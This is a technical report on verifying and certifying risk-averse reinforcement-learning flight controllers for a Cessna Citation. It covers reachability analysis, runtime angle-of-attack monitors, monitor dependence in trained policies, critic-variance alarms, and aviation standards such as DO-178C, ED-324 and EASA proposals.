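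The theorem assumes a perfect filter and dynamics that do not change. Finding the largest safe set for an aircraft would require a very accurate aerodynamic model, and ice changes the aerodynamics in flight. Homola and colleagues also object that predefined safety rules restrict a controller's ability to adapt. In their jammed-rudder test, for example, the aircraft settled at about 10 degrees of sideslip, so a monitor that took over at 5 degrees would never have returned control.

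With an imperfect limiter, the policy still matters:

accidents per hour = times per hour the policy needs the limiter × chance that the limiter fails when needed

Suppose the limiter fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. The aircraft then has an accident about every 1,000 hours if the policy triggers the limiter ten times an hour, but only every 10 million hours if the policy triggers it once in 1,000 hours. Risk-averse training could therefore improve safety greatly if it reduced how often the limiter has to act.

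Splitting the claim also makes it easier to test. To support a rate of one accident in a billion hours, a developer could show that the policy needs the limiter no more than once in 1,000 hours and that the limiter fails no more than once in a million uses. The first takes about 3,000 hours without an intervention, and the second takes about 3 million uses without a failure. Both are feasible in simulation. However, multiplying these two rates is valid only if the limiter is as reliable in the situations where the policy needs it as it was in the tests. This may not hold in icing conditions, for example, because ice can push an aircraft towards a stall and freeze its angle-of-attack sensor at the same time.

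### Reachability analysis step by step

Reachability analysis tries to prove that no flight from a given set of starting conditions can leave the envelope. It does this by tracking a whole set of states at once, instead of the single path that a test flight follows.

The analyst starts with a box of states, such as every angle of attack from 3 to 4 degrees combined with every pitch rate from −1 to 1 degree per second. The software then bounds the network's output over that box. Each hidden unit in the Citation policy adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. If the total can lie between −1 and 3, the unit's output lies between 0 and 3. The software calculates these bounds layer by layer until it has a range for each control-surface deflection.

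Next, the software uses the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach by the next control step. It repeats the two calculations for each later step and compares every set with the envelope. If no set includes an angle of attack above 12 degrees, no modeled flight from the original box can exceed that angle at those steps. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) also covers the moments between control steps by holding the network's output constant while the aircraft moves.

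*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the exact set is usually too hard to compute, so the software computes a larger one that is certain to contain it. If the larger set crosses the limit, the aircraft might be able to stall, or the calculation might be too loose.

The computed range can become too wide quickly. Suppose a pitch error lies between −1 and 1 degree and the controller removes half of it at each step, so the true range halves each time. If the software treats the error and the correction as independent, it has to allow for an error of 1 degree and a correction of half a degree in the wrong direction. The computed range then grows by half at each step. After ten steps it is 58 times its original width, while the true range has shrunk to a thousandth of its original width. Better tools avoid most of this growth by describing the network's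 output as a function of the state, which preserves the link between an error and its correction.

The calculation can also run backwards, starting from the unsafe states and finding every state that could lead to them (*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, 2026). For the Citation, this could show how slow and how low the aircraft can be before recovery is impossible, which is the information a runtime monitor needs.

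### How far the Citation is from a proof

*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies the forward method to a simulated quadcopter with six states. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units steers it towards a target between two spherical obstacles. The analysis covers ten control steps, or 1.0 second of flight.

The Citation policy has two hidden layers of 64 units each, so it is only twice as wide. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the limit for this kind of analysis at networks with hundreds of neurons. The policy has 128 hidden neurons, so its size is not the main obstacle.

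Proof is harder for the Citation aircraft than for the quadcopter. The quadcopter model is linear, and its inputs are thrust and the tangents of the pitch and roll angles, so it assumes that the vehicle reaches any commanded attitude instantly. Controlling attitude is the Citation policy's entire task. The Citation simulator is also nonlinear and has 10 or 12 states, depending on whether it includes horizontal position. Without horizontal position and heading, nine states remain, and splitting each into ten ranges would give a billion starting boxes.

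A long time horizon also makes the proof harder. One second of Citation flight takes 100 control steps, and an 80-second test flight takes 8,000. If the computed set grew by just 1 per cent too much at each step, it would be 2.7 times too wide after one second and about 21,000 times too wide after ten. An analyst can avoid a long horizon by finding a set of states where each state leads to another in the set at the next step. The proof then holds for any length of flight, but the set would have to work for every pitch command the aircraft might receive, including ones it cannot follow.

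Computing time depends on how exact the answer must be. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the computation needed by Reluplex, an early exact method that researchers applied to a collision-avoidance network, grows exponentially with network size. The paper also cites a comparison that found no tool that could both settle every case and handle large problems. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) set a limit of two hours per problem in its benchmarks. One of its test networks, for landing a rocket, has nine inputs, three outputs and 100 hidden units, so it is close in size to the Citation policy. But the analysis checks only whether the network gives the right kind of command, and does not follow the rocket's motion.

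A check of that kind would still be useful for the Citation. An analyst could check whether the policy ever raises the nose further when the angle of attack is above 11 degrees and still rising, for any combination of the other inputs. The inputs do not include the rate of change of angle of attack, so the analyst would have to use pitch rate as a stand-in. The analyst could run this check on all ten risk-averse and ten risk-neutral controllers without an aerodynamic model. It would show whether the caution in the near-stall manoeuvre is typical of risk-averse training, but it would not prove that the aircraft cannot stall.

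The smoothness penalty used in both Delft studies may make such proofs easier. Homola and colleagues say it aims to reduce the policy's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change for a given change in input. A lower constant gives narrower bounds on the control surfaces. However, training encourages a low constant only near the states it visits, while the analysis would check the whole box.

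A full proof also depends on the aircraft model. Because DASMAT's pitching moment is so inaccurate, a proof based on it would be weak evidence about a real pitch-up. The analyst could account for the error by letting the pitching moment vary over a range that covers the flight data, but the computed sets might then be too wide to prove anything. Either way, the developer needs an accurate model, which learned control was supposed to make unnecessary.

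### A monitor for the angle of attack

In runtime assurance, a monitor tracks the aircraft, and a switching rule determines when a simpler backup controller must replace the learned policy. This does not require a proof about the network. Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, recommends this arrangement because developers can build the backup under existing aviation standards.

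ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes this arrangement. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems in general. Under the practice, a developer can use a function too complex to verify in the usual way if verified components keep its behaviour within safe bounds. The practice sets out the architecture, but the developer must still choose and justify those bounds.

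For the Citation, the monitor has to act well before 12 degrees, because the angle of attack keeps rising while the system reacts. A suitable rule is to switch to the backup when

α + rT + r²/(2d) + m ≥ 12 degrees

Here α is the measured angle of attack and r is how fast it is rising. T is the delay before the backup takes effect, d is how strongly the backup slows the rise, and m is an allowance for sensor error and gusts.

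Suppose the angle of attack is rising at 5 degrees per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds, and the backup slows the rise by 20 degrees per second every second. The angle rises 1 degree during the delay and another 0.6 degrees before it stops. Allowing for three times the 0.2-degree error listed for the Citation's vane adds 0.6 degrees, and a 2-metre-per-second upward gust at an airspeed of 60 metres per second adds 1.9 degrees. The total margin is 4.1 degrees, so the backup has to take over at 7.9 degrees.

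Even this could be too late if the policy is still pulling up. If the rise speeds up by 10 degrees per second every second during the delay, the first two parts of the margin grow from 1.6 to 2.4 degrees.

The margin also limits normal flying. When the angle of attack is steady, the rule switches at 9.5 degrees. The risk-averse controller held about 10 degrees in the near-stall manoeuvre, so this monitor would have taken over even though the aircraft was climbing steadily. At 10,000 metres and 90 metres per second, level flight alone requires an angle of attack of roughly 8 to 11 degrees. A developer could leave out the gust allowance in calm air and raise the steady limit to 11.4 degrees, but would then need a reliable way to tell when the air is calm.

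The backup also needs enough height to recover. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft that descends to speed up from 60 to 75 metres per second loses about 100 metres of height. Near the ground, a monitor that checks only angle of attack could hand control to the backup too late to avoid a crash.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe two kinds of runtime monitor. An explicit monitor uses a formula for the safe set that the developer derives in advance. An implicit monitor simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over, and switches to the backup if the simulated path becomes unsafe. In their pendulum example, it simulates up to 100 steps ahead. For the Citation, an implicit monitor could account for height and airspeed, but it would need an aircraft model, and that model's errors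 would affect its predictions.

The developer must also decide when to hand control back. If the pitch command is still 45 degrees, the error will be large and the policy will pull up again immediately. Oh and colleagues call this repeated switching "chattering". One remedy is to lower the pitch command to an angle the aircraft can sustain, so that the error no longer causes the policy to pull up.

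### Envelope protection without learning

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, already limits angle of attack. In normal flight the pilot's sidestick commands a load factor, but near the stall it commands an angle of attack. Even with the stick fully back, the angle stops increasing at a maximum below the stall angle. The engines also go to full thrust automatically if the angle gets too high.

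Such a limiter would probably have done at least as well as the risk-averse controller in the near-stall manoeuvre. Engineers can also state the limiter's limit in degrees and test it, whereas the risk-averse controller's 10 degrees came out of training and could change if it is retrained. The near-stall result is therefore an interesting finding about learning, but it does not give aircraft designers a new capability.

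Envelope protection depends on its sensors. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack data made a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch down twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The following month, an A320 stalled near Perpignan in France during a check flight after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen. The protection did not prevent the stall, and all seven people on board died.

A learned policy might not help in either case, because the Citation controllers also take angle of attack as an input. A frozen sensor would give both the policy and the limiter a wrong reading. A better monitor would compare the sensor's reading with an independent estimate based on airspeed, weight and load factor.

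Risk aversion could add more in situations that no simple rule covers, such as a damaged tail or a jammed rudder. The evidence so far is discouraging, since the Conservative controllers oscillated most when control surfaces failed.

### Policies that come to rely on the monitor

If a monitor is active during training, the policy may never learn to stay safe without it. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 agents, with ten random seeds for each set-up, and then evaluating the policies with the monitor on and off. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. Some agents received a small penalty whenever the monitor intervened.

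These are the success rates for one learning algorithm, PPO, with an implicit monitor and a backup controller.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Monitor on (%) | Monitor off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100 | 100 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| 2D docking | No | 92 | 34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73 | 46 |
| 3D docking | No | 50 | 44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89 | 92 |

In 2D docking, the agents trained without a penalty clearly relied on the monitor. The penalty reduced the gap in success rate between monitor on and monitor off from 58 to 27 percentage points, but it also made the agents less successful with the monitor on. In 3D docking, the penalty improved success both with and without the monitor.

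Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence varies with the random seed, citing large standard deviations as evidence. The standard deviations of the success rates cannot show this. Any yes-or-no result with a 34 per cent success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether every agent succeeds about a third of the time or about a third of the agents always succeed and the rest always fail. Separate success rates for the ten agents would show whether the seed matters.

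Dependence on the monitor was less common with SAC, which is closer to the Citation algorithms, but SAC also struggled to learn the docking task. The most reliable method was to train without a monitor and penalise every violation of a safety limit. This method suits flight control because a stall in a simulator does no harm, but the Citation reward would first need a penalty for stalling.

Other experiments are more favourable to training with the monitor on. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that this approach eliminated violations during training, improved final performance and reduced chattering. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots learn to choose tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, provided that the same monitor stays in place after training. The policies in *Learning When to Act* (2026) also choose how long to wait between control updates. Policies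 trained without a monitor needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many updates, because the monitor made longer waits safe. But when the researchers fixed the waiting time in the pendulum task, the monitor intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps, so the learned policy contributed little.

These results fit the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which covers a policy's performance only with the filter on. A policy that proposes an unsafe action at every step can still count as optimal if the filter always corrects it. On a real aircraft, that policy would depend constantly on the runtime monitor. A developer should therefore report how often the monitor intervenes per flight hour and repeat the simulated tests with it switched off. Neither Delft study included a monitor, so it is not yet known whether their risk-averse controllers would need intervention less often.

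### The critic's variance as a warning

Seres and colleagues suggest another kind of monitor. They call the variance of the critic's return distribution "a valuable predictor of flight risk" and recommend finding a use for the critic after training. An aircraft could carry the critic and raise an alarm when the variance gets too high. Sherifi similarly lists a network's confidence as something a runtime monitor could check.

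The evidence for this is limited. In the near-stall test by Homola and colleagues, the variance did rise, but it was highest for the smoothest controllers, so using one alarm threshold for all controllers would have flagged those in particular.

Variance also measures uncertainty, which is different from danger. Suppose a stall costs L points and has probability p. The standard deviation of the return is then

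L · √( p(1 − p) )

The standard deviation is largest when a stall is as likely as not and falls to zero as a stall becomes certain, so a 99 per cent chance of stalling gives the same value as a 1 per cent chance. An alarm based on a low quantile of the return would avoid this problem, but it would still miss a stall during which the aircraft tracked well. A separate critic that predicts time above the stall angle would be more suitable.

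The warning might also come too late. Because of discounting, the critic mostly predicts the next second or so of tracking, while the loss of airspeed that leads to a stall can take much longer.

Before trusting the alarm, a developer would need to check the critic's calibration. About 10 per cent of actual returns should fall below its 10 per cent quantile, both in ordinary flight and near the stall. The overall figure can hide poor calibration near the stall. If the aircraft spends 2 per cent of its time there, and 59 per cent of returns fall below the quantile there compared with 9 per cent in ordinary flight, the overall figure is still 10 per cent. The critic may also be miscalibrated for the finished controller because it learns the returns of the exploring policy, which include a bonus for varied actions.

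False alarms would be a problem because stalls are rare. Suppose an aircraft approaches a stall once in 10,000 flight hours, and the alarm catches 95 per cent of these approaches but also sounds falsely once in 100 hours. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would then be real. For half of them to be real, false alarms would have to be about as rare as stall approaches. Since the critic makes 360,000 predictions an hour, that would allow only about one false alarm in 3.6 billion predictions.

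Missed alarms need their own tests, in which an alarm that sounds too late for the backup to recover the aircraft counts as a miss. By the zero-failure formula, 59 stall approaches in a row without a miss would show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent, and 299 would show that it is at most 1 per cent. The tests should include turns, gusts, ice and faulty sensors, and the developer should not have used any of these approaches to set the alarm threshold.

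Conformal prediction can set an alarm threshold from recorded flights. If the threshold is the highest variance seen in 9,999 safe flights, the chance of a false alarm on the next safe flight is at most 1 in 10,000. This guarantee requires the new flight to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, data from feedback control often break this condition. A new season, a different load or a retrained policy could break it.

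The critic should also have to outperform the simpler angle-of-attack rule above. A developer could run both on the same flights, set to give the same number of false alarms, and compare how many stalls each detects and how early. If the critic does no better, there is little reason to add a second neural network to the aircraft.

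## Aviation standards: what they cover and what a risk-sensitive controller would have to show

No approved aviation standard explains how to certify a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning. The closest document, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. It covers only supervised learning, and its highest level of rigour is two below the level that a large aeroplane's primary flight controls normally need. To fly passengers with a risk-averse controller today, a developer would have to work from general system-safety rules and agree the rest with the certification authority. Those rules limit how often the aircraft may fail dangerously, whatever objective the developer used in training.

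### From the severity of a failure to a probability target

Under the rules for large aeroplanes, a developer begins with a functional hazard assessment, which lists the ways each aircraft function could fail and classifies each failure by its worst effect. The classification determines how rare the failure must be. It also sets the development assurance level (DAL), which specifies how rigorously the function must be developed.

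| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | C |
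| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited serious accidents from all systems together to one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them.

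Each failure condition has its own limit, and one controller can contribute to several conditions, such as a runaway elevator, a stall close to the ground and a complete loss of pitch control. The limits are relevant to the Cessna Citation II because the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it in the transport category, which also includes airliners.

Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail because parts break at rates they can measure. A software error, however, is present from the first flight and causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Testing alone cannot show that software fails only once in a billion hours, so regulators ask for a development process that matches the DAL instead of a failure probability. Level A software has therefore passed the strictest process, but nobody has measured whether it fails that rarely.

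Primary flight control usually belongs at level A because the aircraft cannot fly without it, and a wrong deflection can be as dangerous as none. If the elevator runs to its limit just after take-off, the crew may have only seconds to respond. The level also depends on how much authority the controller has. If a learned controller could move the elevator by only 1 degree and the pilot could easily overpower it, its worst failure might be classified as major rather than catastrophic. The Delft policies, by contrast, command the full range of all three control surfaces.

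An independent backup can lower the level. The industry guidelines for developing aircraft systems, ARP4754B and its companion ARP4761A, let a developer build one function to level A and a second to a level as low as C if the two are independent and a catastrophe happens only when both go wrong. The second function's level must still match the worst effect that function can have by itself.

Light aircraft also have less strict safety targets. For single-engine piston aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds, FAA guidance sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a million flight hours and accepts level C software. Testing a controller against that limit would take about 3 million hours without a failure. A simulator running 100 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processor cores could complete them in three hours. A light aeroplane is therefore a more realistic first candidate for a learned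 controller than a business jet, although its simulator would need the same validation.

### Where a trained network departs from DO-178C

DO-178C is the standard that regulators normally accept for airborne software. It has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Many of these objectives concern the chain from high-level requirements to low-level requirements to source code. A low-level requirement must be detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

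For a conventional angle-of-attack limiter, the high-level requirement might be to keep the angle below 12 degrees. A low-level requirement would give the formula for reducing the elevator command as the angle approaches the limit, and a reviewer could point to the lines of code that implement it.

The Citation policy has the same kind of high-level requirement but no equivalent of the formula. With seven inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and three outputs, it contains about 4,900 weights and biases. Nobody can say what any individual weight should be, so the developer has difficulty showing that the low-level requirements are accurate and comply with the high-level ones, that the code traces back to them, and that the tests cover them. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA on their draft standard, identifies this as a gap in current certification,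 because a machine-developed low-level design is not directly traceable to functional needs.

The structural coverage objectives pose a different problem because a network can meet them too easily. They require the developer to measure how much of the code the tests exercise, partly to expose code that no requirement calls for. At level A, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome.

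The program that evaluates the Citation policy consists of a few loops that multiply, add and replace negative totals with zero. One or two sets of inputs would exercise every statement and both outcomes of the only important decision, which is whether a total is negative. Yet the first hidden layer alone can divide the space of seven inputs into as many as 700 million regions, each with a different combination of active units. Full coverage of the code would therefore provide almost no evidence of how the aircraft behaves in most of those regions.

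A network is well suited to other objectives. The policy performs the same set of about 4,700 multiplications at each control step, so its running time and memory use are easy to predict. Developers can also test the finished program against its high-level requirements and check that it runs correctly on the flight computer.

A developer might treat the weights as data instead of code. DO-178C allows this for values such as the performance figures of a particular engine, but the developer must show that the values are correct, and there is no formula to check the weights against. The developer could instead trust the training software, but a tool must be qualified if its output is used without being checked. For level A software, qualification takes nearly as much rigour as the airborne software itself. The simulator and the machine-learning libraries would probably both need to be qualified,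 which would be a huge task.

The conflict is smaller for less critical functions. At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for verifying low-level requirements or measuring structural coverage. Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos (2024), in *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations*, describe work by Dmitriev and colleagues showing that a low-criticality machine-learning system can comply with current standards under certain assumptions about its development, which apply only to supervised learning.

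### ED-324/ARP6983 leaves reinforcement learning for later

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write technical standards for aviation, has been working since 2019 on a standard for systems that contain machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324.

The committee described the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025. The first issue covers models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It applies only up to DAL C, so a developer cannot use it when the functional hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The committee left reinforcement learning to a second issue.

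The first issue of ED-324 has not been published. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. It also lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. That report will analyse the gaps in ED-324, so it is unlikely to serve as a standard for learned controllers.

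If the second issue covered reinforcement learning but kept the DAL limit at level C, it would still exclude a controller with sole authority over the Citation's elevator.

A developer might try to bring a learned controller within the scope of the first issue by training a second network to copy it. Each labelled training example would pair seven inputs with the control deflections that the original policy chose. This would technically be supervised learning, but the labels would be only as safe as the policy that produced them. A person can check the label on a photograph of a runway, but no one can determine the correct elevator deflection from a pitch error and an angle of attack, particularly when the airspeed is missing.

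In supervised learning, the developer also collects the training data beforehand and can check whether it represents the conditions of use, whereas in reinforcement learning the data depends partly on what the policy does. A risk-averse policy tends to avoid dangerous conditions, so its training data contains fewer examples of them, as seems to have happened with the Conservative controller near the stall. Risk aversion would therefore make a requirement for representative data harder to meet, unless the developer started some training flights near the stall.

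The committee's treatment of performance is also hard to apply to flight control. SAE International and EUROCAE say the draft takes a performance-based approach because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". For a network that detects runways, a missed runway is both an error and a danger. But in the near-stall manoeuvre by Seres and colleagues, the controller that stalled earned the higher return. A threshold on angle of attack would have detected the stall, but one on tracking error would have favoured the controller that stalled.

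### EASA's first proposal and its limits

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules for AI. Article 108 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

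EASA's proposal excludes reinforcement learning for now. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning. It is limited to AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2).

EASA will need a second proposal to connect these general specifications to the rules for particular areas of aviation. It had planned to publish that proposal in 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal.

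In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says it will initially limit how critical an AI system can be and will not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers must train updates offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process, and operators must watch for changes in performance once the system is in service.

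The Delft policies would meet the ban on learning in operation because their weights are fixed after training, but the controllers that add Incremental Dual Heuristic Programming would not, because they adjust weights throughout the flight. The ban is awkward for developers because those controllers coped better with several simulated failures than the frozen policies did, and continuous learning was also associated with a better pass rate in the Citation flight trials. Those trials were supervised research flights, which do not need the same approval as a product for passenger aircraft.

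It is unclear which of EASA's levels an inner-loop flight controller belongs to. At Level 2, the AI can act automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it can act with little or no human intervention in real time. A pilot chooses the pitch command and could switch the Citation controller off, which suggests Level 2. But the controller makes 100 decisions a second, and if the angle of attack rises at 5 degrees per second, it goes from 8 to 12 degrees in 0.8 seconds. A pilot could not realistically supervise control at that speed. EASA warns authorities that placing a human in the loop is not enough on its own.

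Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 systems, or Level 3 systems that a person can override, before 2035. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical use. An investigator could exactly reproduce every calculation in a network as small as the Citation policy, but the association's objection would still apply because those calculations do not explain why the chosen deflection is safe.

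### The June 2026 concept paper

EASA's concept papers show developers what the agency is likely to expect before formal rules exist. EASA describes Issue 02, published in March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning. EASA can refer to it in an individual certification project, although it is not definitive guidance. EASA also based the terms of reference for its current rulemaking on Issue 02.

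EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. It is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current AI roadmap, so it is the most important European text for anyone developing a learned flight controller. EASA may revise it after the consultation, so its draft objectives are not settled requirements.

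mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay about the paper's opening chapters, explains the general approach. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims instead to bound the uncertainty. The developer describes the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data or scenarios represent them, and provides evidence that the system also works in cases it has not met before. This description of operating conditions partly replaces the link from each requirement to a line of code.

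For the Citation, the description would need ranges of airspeed, altitude, weight, centre of gravity, icing, gusts, sensor faults and pitch commands. Training covered far fewer conditions than an aircraft meets in service. The twelve unfamiliar tests by Homola and colleagues were useful for exploring conditions outside training. For certification, the developer would have to include those conditions in the description and support them with evidence, or show that another system takes over when the aircraft encounters them. The policy cannot detect all of these conditions by itself because it does not receive airspeed or altitude.

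The essay also describes a possible concession called net safety benefit, under which EASA could reduce an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The concession would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so a risk-averse controller with full authority over the elevator could not use it to move from level A to level B, even if the controller prevented more stalls than it caused.

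*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for describing an AI system's operating conditions but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. For example, a developer might know that the training scenarios must be representative without knowing how many approaches to a stall they need to include.

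### The FAA's case-by-case position

The FAA also accepts that its usual methods are insufficient for machine learning. Its page on the subject, *Technical Discipline*, states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats systems that learn their behaviour as a new challenge and calls for their safety to be demonstrated before they are used in aviation.

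In the United States, the FAA starts from individual applications. A developer proposes a system, and the two sides write an issue paper that records the unresolved questions and how they have agreed to answer them. The FAA plans to develop broader standards from this experience. In 2024, Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency expected to publish a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early in development.

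A developer of a risk-averse controller could seek approval through a case-by-case process, which, unlike ED-324, does not exclude reinforcement learning in advance. But this process is less predictable, and the developer could spend years collecting evidence and then learn that the authority wanted a different kind.

A US research report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It lists runtime assurance as one way to reduce risk and concludes that safety-critical use of AI will need significant advances in assurance. Its research ended in September 2024, so it does not cover the latest European drafts.

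### A safety case for reinforcement learning

While the standards remain incomplete, a developer can organise the evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The University of York's AMLAS is a method for building one for a component that uses supervised learning. It covers the component's safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, in that order. Researchers have adapted the method to reinforcement learning, using the example of a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision.

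Ribeiro and colleagues propose more specific requirements for aviation. Their framework is an academic proposal, but it shows what a regulator might ask for. It covers the algorithm, the simulated environment and aircraft, the actions, the hazards and later updates. The requirements become stricter from level D to level A, depending on how severe a failure would be and how much authority the software has. An applicant at level A must also meet the requirements for all lower levels. Ribeiro and colleagues put attitude control in their most safety-critical category.

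At level A, the developer would have to train the policy in the real environment or a high-fidelity simulator, and use real data from the aircraft that will carry it. The published Delft policies would not qualify, because their simulator is based on a different Citation model.

The developer would also have to limit a deep-learning controller to combinations of states and actions that have already been tested. Taken literally, this is impossible with continuous inputs, because the aircraft almost never encounters exactly the same seven input values twice. A practical version would divide each input into ranges. Ten ranges per input give 10 million combinations, and the 750,000 time steps in a Delft training run could cover at most 7.5 per cent of them.

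The network is so small that calculating the policy's output at one point in every cell would be quick, but deciding whether each output is safe would be much harder. The analyst would also need to vary airspeed and altitude, which are not among the seven inputs. With ten ranges for each, the number of cells rises to a billion.

The framework calls for a "high level of fidelity" but does not specify how accurate the simulator must be. It also has no separate requirements for the reward function or the risk measure, although both strongly influence what the policy learns. A developer of a risk-sensitive controller would therefore need to extend the framework.

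### The evidence a risk-sensitive controller would need

The developer first has to decide whether to claim that a particular controller is safe enough or that risk-averse training makes controllers safer. The first claim requires evidence about that controller, but not proof that its risk measure helped, because an authority approves the finished system and would accept a safe risk-neutral policy just as readily. The second claim requires comparisons across many training runs.

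The second claim matters if the developer wants credit for untested conditions on the grounds that risk-averse training should make the controller careful there. This would be hard to defend with current evidence, because DSAC does not meet the conditions of the robustness theorems and its critic does not reliably indicate uncertainty in unfamiliar states. A sensible developer would claim no credit for the risk measure and rely on the finished controller's results.

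The table separates existing requirements, proposals, and inferences based on the evidence about these controllers. Developers should also check the table against the reinforcement learning objectives in EASA's Proposed Issue 03.

| Evidence | Basis | Position of the Citation controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified and classified | Existing requirement | No published hazard assessment |
| Each hazard linked to a reward term, training limit or monitor | Inference; existing rules require links to safety requirements and tests | No direct link for stall |
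| Risk measure and parameter justified | Inference | Results cover few settings |
| Flight behaviour calculated as accurately as it could be measured | Existing requirement when calculation replaces flight tests | Inaccurate pitching moment |
| Training simulator shown to represent the aircraft | Proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues | Based on a different Citation model |
| Rare hazards counted in the finished policy | Existing probability targets; applying them directly to a learned policy is an inference | No stall rates |
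| Policy identified and frozen | Existing requirement for identified software; drafts exclude learning in service | Frozen, but some records conflict |
| Independent monitor | Existing guidelines allow credit for it | No monitor |

### Hazards, rewards and the choice of risk setting

A hazard assessment for the Citation would quickly expose gaps in the reward. For RUN-DSAC, the links would look roughly like this.

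| Hazard | What discourages it during training | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | No direct penalty | A penalty or limit based on angle of attack |
| Excessive bank or load | Episode ends beyond 75 degrees of roll | A limit on load |
| Hitting the ground | Episode ends below 100 metres | Training flights that start low enough to reach it |
| Control oscillation | Penalty for abrupt changes in output | Training with damaged or jammed controls |
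| False angle-of-attack reading | Nothing | Training with failed sensors, or an independent check |

The roll limit shows why each number needs to be justified. In a level turn at 75 degrees of bank, the wings have to support almost 3.9 times the aircraft's weight. The structural rules for large aeroplanes never require designers to allow for more than 3.8 times the weight in an upward manoeuvre. A controller could therefore stay within the training limit and still overload the structure.

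The developer would not have to put every hazard into the reward. A conventional limiter could prevent stalls, and a policy might learn to avoid them anyway, as the risk-averse controller apparently did in one manoeuvre. The reward still matters, though some engineers might argue that only the finished behaviour does. Tests cannot cover every situation, so the authority needs some reason to expect good behaviour in untested ones, and a reward that favours stalling is a reason to expect bad behaviour.

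To justify the risk setting, the developer could compare the hazard results of several settings and then test the chosen policy on new flights. The safety case should include the settings that worked badly, to help the authority judge whether the good result was luck.

The records would also have to identify the risk setting unambiguously. DO-178C requires developers to control the versions of their software and the data behind it. The published risk settings for the near-stall controller conflict, and the printed schedule for Conservative RUN-DSAC is faulty. These may be reporting errors, but an authority could not accept test results without knowing which controller produced them.

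### Flight behaviour and the simulator

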